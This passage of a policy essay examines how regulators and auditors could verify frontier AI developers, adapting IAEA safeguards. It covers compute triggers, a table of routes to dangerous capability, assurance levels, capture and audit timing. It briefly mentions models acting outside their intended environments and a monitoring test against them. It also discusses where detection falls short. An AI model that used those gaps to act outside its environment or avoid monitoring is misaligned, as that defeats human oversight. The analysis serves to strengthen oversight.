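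Supporters of compute triggers reply that compute is a practical measure and directly connected to the risk. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes it as strongly correlated with a model's abilities and fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Caputo adds that large-scale pretraining requires scarce resources that regulators can track, and that its results are roughly predictable, so governments have time to prepare. Belfield argues that companies also benefit, because smaller training runs avoid the extra scrutiny.

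These replies are strongest for very large training runs and weaker for the second run on Model A and for reinforcement learning that improves a model with little extra compute. The claim that compute is easy to verify needs some qualification, because an outsider may be unable to tell a hidden training run from inefficient use of the chips. Accountants already audit companies' spending, but a company could describe AI research as something else.

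A spending trigger can also miss developers capable of building a dangerous model, because it identifies only the companies at the frontier. Suppose a developer spends $300 million a year, all of it on computing. That is well below the $1 billion trigger, but at the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, the developer could train a model that would have taken $1.8 billion worth of computing a year earlier.

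Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, though they think such rules would still be necessary. They worry less about a large company splitting itself up to stay below the limit, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be obvious.

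The Center for Data Innovation would rather have the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation maintain a definition based on the abilities that matter for each risk. Such a definition would come closest to what the laws are meant to control, but the rules would not apply until regulators learned of an ability.

The two state laws already combine the approaches. They use a model's training compute and the company's revenue to decide who is covered, then impose duties about security, governance and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of combination a sensible intermediate step. It brings many of the benefits of regulating the company, but a developer whose models all stay below 10<sup>26</sup> operations is never covered, however large.

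### Why a duty is not yet a check

A law can cover a whole company without anyone verifying all of it. The IAEA's agreements, for example, covered undeclared nuclear material long before its inspectors looked for any. AI regulators are further behind than the IAEA was then, because they have no inspectors. California will receive a developer's framework, reports and summaries of internal risk, all written by the developer.

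These documents have some value even without inspections. A false statement about catastrophic risk is now illegal unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. Whistleblowers and journalists can compare what a company published with what they know. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from published documents but must keep the full text for five years, so investigators could examine it later.

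The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer that California considers large. If a company could gain $10 million by leaving out an awkward finding, the deterrence formula for nuclear inspections gives the chance of detection needed to make a $1 million penalty effective:

10 ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 91%.

With a $15 million penalty, the required detection rate falls to 40%. The gain is an invented figure, and a real company would also worry about lawsuits, its reputation and penalties for several violations at once. But a state that depends on the company's own documents is unlikely to detect nine omissions out of ten, so these laws probably work better on companies that want to comply than on those determined to hide something.

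### Which routes the rules reach

The table below is an illustration based on the map of twelve routes, and it assumes a developer large enough for every rule to apply. "Yes" means that the rule creates some duty for a developer that takes the route openly, not that anyone would notice a developer taking it in secret.

No rule clearly covers staff who make small changes to an open model or train a small model on another model's outputs, unless the company decides to treat the result as a frontier model. A large training run on rented chips counts towards the compute thresholds, but none of the three laws requires a developer to declare the chips. Assessors also have the least evidence about these routes.

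| Route | EU AI Act and Code | California and New York | Company policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New large training run | Yes, above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Yes, above 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |
| Further training of an existing model | Partly, through continuing risk assessment | Only if the model's total passes 10<sup>26</sup> | Partly; the company decides when to retest |
| Learning from another model's outputs | Not if the new model is small | Not if the new model is small | Only if the company treats it as a frontier model |
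| Building on open weights | Not if the change is small | Not if the change is small | Only if the company treats it as a frontier model |
| Rented or affiliated compute | The resulting model, if large enough, but not the chips | The resulting model, if large enough, but not the chips | The resulting model, if the company tests it |
| Tools and cooperating agents | Partly, through risk assessment | Partly, through the framework | Partly, if tests include the tools |
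| Public access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publication of weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partner access | Yes, once the model is on the EU market | Yes, unless partners mainly develop or test the model | Usually |
| Internal deployment | Weakly before the model reaches the market | Yes, through summaries, normally every three months | Partly; OpenAI requires a review first |
| Theft or leak | Yes, including reports of serious breaches | Security practices, but incident reports only after death, injury or catastrophic harm | Yes, in 11 of 12 policies |
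| Model acting outside its intended environment | Partly, if it causes a serious incident | Partly; reports only after injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | Partly; 4 of 12 policies list a threat of this kind |

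## How an assessor could reach a judgement on a whole developer

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. Under the accord, each company is to have strong internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that evaluates internal and external auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) noted that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. The companies agreed on the hiring date in December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors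 to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Illinois has gone further with a new law that requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An auditor under either arrangement still has to turn test results, records and interviews into a judgement about the company.

### One assessment, step by step

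The IAEA's yearly cycle suggests a sequence. The version below is an illustration that uses the invented developer of Model A.

1. A lead assessor follows the developer for several years, much as a state evaluation group follows a state, and brings in specialists in security, biology and computing.
2. The developer declares a baseline: every model it holds, including unreleased and modified ones, every chip it owns or rents, and every partner or contractor with access to its weights.
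3. The team lists the routes to a dangerous capability and estimates how long each would take this developer.
4. It sets technical objectives for the important steps and plans checks, with the most effort on steps that several routes share.
5. It follows up anything that does not fit. The invented cluster had 3 million unexplained chip-hours, so the team would ask for an explanation, compare it with the job records and interview the engineers.
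6. It draws a conclusion, which includes what it could not check.
7. The conclusion changes the next round of checks. If something is wrong, it also goes to the board, a regulator or both.

The team exercises much of its judgement in the follow-up. If the engineers can show that they ran the customer service at 29% utilization, the team can close the question. If they kept no records, the team has to decide whether to leave the question open, and an auditor who hopes to renew a contract has a reason to close the question.

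### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed a way to state how much confidence an audit deserves. In their "frontier AI auditing", outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, security failures such as the theft of model weights, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

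Each audit has one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time | Access | Resistance to deception | Readiness, estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Auditors largely trust the company's statements | Possible already | $300,000–600,000 |
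| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; compute records; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Can expose negligence and selective reporting, but assumes no active deception | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Can expose most concealment | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
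| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; unannounced inspections; several independently chosen teams | Can expose deliberate, well-funded deception | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible as of January 2026. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at AAL-1.

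The levels differ greatly in how well they detect hidden work, such as the biological version of Model A. AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors cannot detect undisclosed training runs. Someone might mention the biological run in an AAL-2 interview, but the auditor could not count on it. An AAL-3 auditor could rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size, and only an AAL-4 auditor could expect to find relatively small ones. Audits at the levels within reach can therefore support a finding that a declaration is correct, but they provide much less evidence about whether it is complete.

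An assurance level also describes how thoroughly auditors look but doesn't specify where, so two AAL-2 audits with the same budget could examine different routes. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may test a company's best-behaved model while its partners use a riskier one, or approve a secure public service while the stored weights are poorly protected. With a list of routes, auditors could at least mark the ones they had not examined.

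### Writing the conclusion

The IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities or, more modestly, that the declared material did. An assessor of an AI developer would need to be more specific, because the chance of detection varies so much between routes. A conclusion about the invented developer might contain these findings:

| Subject | Illustrative finding |
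|---|---|
| Declared models, computing and test results | Accurate |
| Undeclared training on declared chips | No sign of a run above 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations; no conclusion about smaller runs |
| Undeclared training on other chips | No sign of a large run in payments or interviews; no conclusion about small runs |
| Copies of the weights | No unapproved copy in the access records, which administrators could have altered |
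| Models acting outside their environments | Monitoring caught 45 of 50 planted tests |

The biological run used far fewer than the 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations that inspectors could reliably detect on the invented cluster, so this conclusion would be true but would not cover that run.

Critics worry that the public will trust an audit more than it deserves. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that badly designed assessment could miss the most consequential risks or protect companies more than people. Similarly, many people believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, although the auditors set out to do less than that.

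Brundage and colleagues reply that every report should state its scope, exclusions and assurance level, and the auditor should confirm that any public summary is fair. This would help careful readers, but a company will be tempted to announce only that it passed. An assessor could reduce the problem by refusing to give a single overall grade and requiring the summary to include every "no conclusion" finding.

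### Audit from inside the company

The accord also gives a role to internal auditors, who examine a company's governance, risk management and controls and report directly to its board. Gomez and colleagues set out four choices for a developer that wants an internal audit function.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Models; surrounding systems, such as access controls; governance | Model audits give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but cost the most and go out of date fastest |
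| Who does the work | Employees; an internal head of audit with outside specialists; an outside firm | Employees expose fewer secrets, while an outside firm is more independent |
| How often | Yearly; two or four times a year; after particular events; continuously | Frequent audits stay relevant, but interrupt development and safety teams |
| What auditors see | Policies; internal reports; interviews and incident records; logs, code and model tests | Technical access improves the audit, but increases the risk of leaks |

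They favour a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit controls who sees the most sensitive information and outside specialists add credibility. Internal auditors usually plan by risk instead of visiting every department, which resembles the IAEA's move from fixed checklists to objectives. The internal auditors could keep the map of routes up to date between an outside assessor's visits.

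But an internal audit team depends on the company for its budget and its members' careers. Gomez and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that auditors can stay independent in fast-moving companies controlled by their founders. Outsourcing the work reduces this problem but does not remove it, since the outside firm would still report to the company's board. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself.

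This matters more for some routes than for others. A developer wants to know about an open internet connection in a test environment, so its internal auditors have good reason to find and report one. They are much less likely to expose a project that senior managers have decided to hide.

### Lighter checks after a clean finding

A state with the broader conclusion can move to lighter routine checks, which saved inspection time at reactors. A similar reward would give AI developers a reason to cooperate, but a clean finding justifies lighter checks only if the assessor had a good chance of detecting any problem that existed.

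Suppose that one developer in ten has a hidden project. An assessor with a 90% chance of finding such a project looks and finds nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that this developer has one falls to about 1%:

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011.

If the assessor had only a 20% chance of finding the project, the probability that it exists is still about 8% after a search finds nothing, barely lower than before.

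An assessor should therefore relax checks one route at a time. After a year of good compute records, the assessor might rerun fewer samples of declared training, having had a good chance of noticing a large hidden run. That would not justify relaxing checks on copied weights, where the evidence is weaker and nobody can undo a mistake. Occasional unannounced checks should continue on every route, so that a developer cannot count on going unchecked.

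### Different checks for different developers

Identical checks would waste effort, because a developer with 200,000 chips has different routes open to it than one with 2,000. But a company facing heavier inspection will suspect favouritism, as some governments did in the dispute of 2012 to 2014. The IAEA responded by publishing six factors, most of which have a plausible equivalent for AI developers. The equivalents below are illustrations.

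| IAEA factor | Equivalent for a developer | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement and latest conclusion | Laws and contracts that apply; latest finding | Available checks and their frequency |
| Fuel cycle and technical capabilities | Chips owned or rented; abilities of its strongest model, released or not | Routes and their ranking |
| National accounting authority | Quality of internal audit, job records and monitoring | How far the assessor can use the developer's own work |
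| Measures the IAEA can use | Whether sites can accommodate sensors, network taps or unannounced visits | Choice of checks |
| Cooperation | Speed and completeness of answers | Amount of follow-up |
| Experience in the state | Past incidents and unexplained discrepancies | Choice of checks and amount of follow-up |

An assessor of an AI developer should also consider the tools and freedom the developer gives its own models, because these affect how easily a model could act outside its intended environment. The assessor should leave out the politics of the company's owners and guesses about their motives.

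Publishing the factors alone would not be enough. Bytchkov and Cooley report that it remains unclear how the IAEA systematically assesses its factors and applies them to a particular state. They also warn that highly customized objectives may be counterproductive if the results lack objectivity and transparency. An assessor of AI developers could publish the rules for rating each factor and give each company its own ratings, with reasons, so that the company could contest them.

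As a further safeguard, Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the two reach very different conclusions, the difference probably reflects the auditors more than the company. Repeating every audit would nearly double the cost, but an oversight body could repeat a few chosen at random.

### What each side keeps from the other

The IAEA keeps its plans from states because they reveal which steps are hard to detect. That reason is weaker for an AI developer, because several of the routes are accidents that the developer wants to prevent. Its engineers can also correct mistakes about its systems. An assessor could reasonably share the list of routes, the time estimates and the facts behind them, but withhold the timing of visits, the test questions and the estimated chance of detecting each step.

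Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft report, respond to preliminary conclusions, and put its objections on record. They would also give the full report to the board and relevant executives. Sharing this much makes sense when the main danger is carelessness. If executives might be hiding something, the assessor should withhold the parts that describe gaps in detection, or send them only to a regulator.

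Developers reasonably fear losing their secrets. At least two frontier AI companies have had research stolen, and an auditor with several clients could carry ideas from one rival to another. Companies in other industries manage comparable risks during mergers by having a small, separate team read confidential documents in a controlled room. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises, use monitored computers and accept legal liability for leaks.

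Another common precaution is to divide the secrets among several auditors. This works well for separate technical checks but badly for a judgement about the whole company. If one auditor sees the cloud bills and another sees the list of projects, they might both miss a bill with no matching project, so at least one trusted person has to see both.

### Who pays, and how much

An assessor can gradually come to serve the interests of the company it assesses, a problem known as capture. The risk is greatest when the company chooses and pays the assessor. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight.

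In financial auditing, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can threaten the firm's independence. A firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord and no one else, for equal fees, would receive about 17% from each, above both limits. The firm would need other kinds of client or another source of money. Insurers could pay, or a regulator could collect a levy from the industry and assign the auditors.

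Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that inspects the auditors and can revoke their credentials. The United States created such a body for financial auditors after Enron. Government inspectors would not depend on fees, but they might lack enough expertise and could come under political pressure.

The estimated costs of the four levels are very uncertain, but they are small for a large developer. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue above which California applies its stricter duties. Audits could also save money, because customers and insurers could rely on one assessment instead of each doing their own.

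Staff may be harder to find than money. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) about 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute more than 100 technical staff.

Nobody appears to have published how many people an audit of a whole developer would need. Assuming a specialist costs $300,000 a year, $1 million would pay for just over three specialists for a year. That seems too few to examine twelve routes in depth, so the published estimates may be too low for an assessment based on path analysis.

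### Small developers

A $300,000 audit is trivial for Google but could be ruinous for a company with twenty employees. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon a product rather than pay for even a basic one. Their scheme limits the problem by covering only developers within about a year of the state of the art and by reserving AAL-2 for the leaders. They acknowledge that their definition would leave out a small company whose specialized model is dangerous but performs poorly on general tests.

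The IAEA was right to excuse states with little nuclear material from most inspections under its small quantities protocols, but it should not have excused them from an initial report as well. A small AI developer could similarly skip routine inspections but still file a short yearly declaration of its models, rented computing and work in dangerous fields. The assessor could then visit a few small developers at random, along with any whose declaration suggested a short route to a dangerous capability.

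### Powers that the IAEA lacks

A national regulator can have much stronger powers over a company than the IAEA has over a state. The IAEA can't seize a state's records, make its scientists answer questions under oath, or enter an undeclared site without the state's consent. When Iran gave no credible explanation for three old sites, the agency could only report this to its board. A legislature can give a regulator the power to demand documents and testimony from a company. It can also let courts enforce those demands and set criminal penalties for lying or destroying evidence.

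Such powers could help most with small projects, where technical evidence is weakest. In the earlier whistleblower example, a project known to five people had about a 5% chance of coming to light. Suppose that questioning under oath raises each person's chance of revealing it from 1% to 20%. The chance that at least one of them does so becomes

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 67%.

Both individual figures are invented, and colleagues may agree on a story. The regulator also has to know whom to question, which is a good reason to keep a list of the people with access to model weights.

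Few AI regulators have used powers like these. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's law as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and allowing government bodies to verify their claims. But the law doesn't provide for inspections, and Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

A private auditor has only the powers in its contract. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The IAEA can similarly withhold the broader conclusion. These responses put pressure on a company that wants a clean report, but little on one that would rather have no report than reveal what it is doing. A regulator could then step in, but it would have less power over the company's affiliates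 and rented chips abroad.

### Developers that change in months

An assessor with legal powers would still have to keep pace with new models. The IAEA can draw its conclusions once a year because a state usually needs years to build a hidden plant. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that rate, one or two major models would come out during a six-month audit, and three would come out between yearly conclusions, each putting the latest conclusion out of date. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

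Brundage and colleagues would time each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases when they happened, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any moment. Each finding would list the conditions it depended on, such as a model version or a set of safeguards, and would lapse automatically if one of them changed.

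It is hard to decide which changes should cancel a finding. A developer would never have a valid finding if every software update cancelled it, but if only a new model did, the developer could connect an old model to powerful new tools and keep its favourable finding. Brundage and colleagues say that there is no agreed threshold yet.

The assessor could use the map of routes to identify important changes, which would be those that opened a route, made one much shorter or disabled a check on which the conclusion relied. For example, connecting Model A to the internet would suspend the finding about models acting outside their environments, but the finding about declared compute could stand. The assessor would depend on the developer to report such changes promptly, and so would also need to look for unreported ones.
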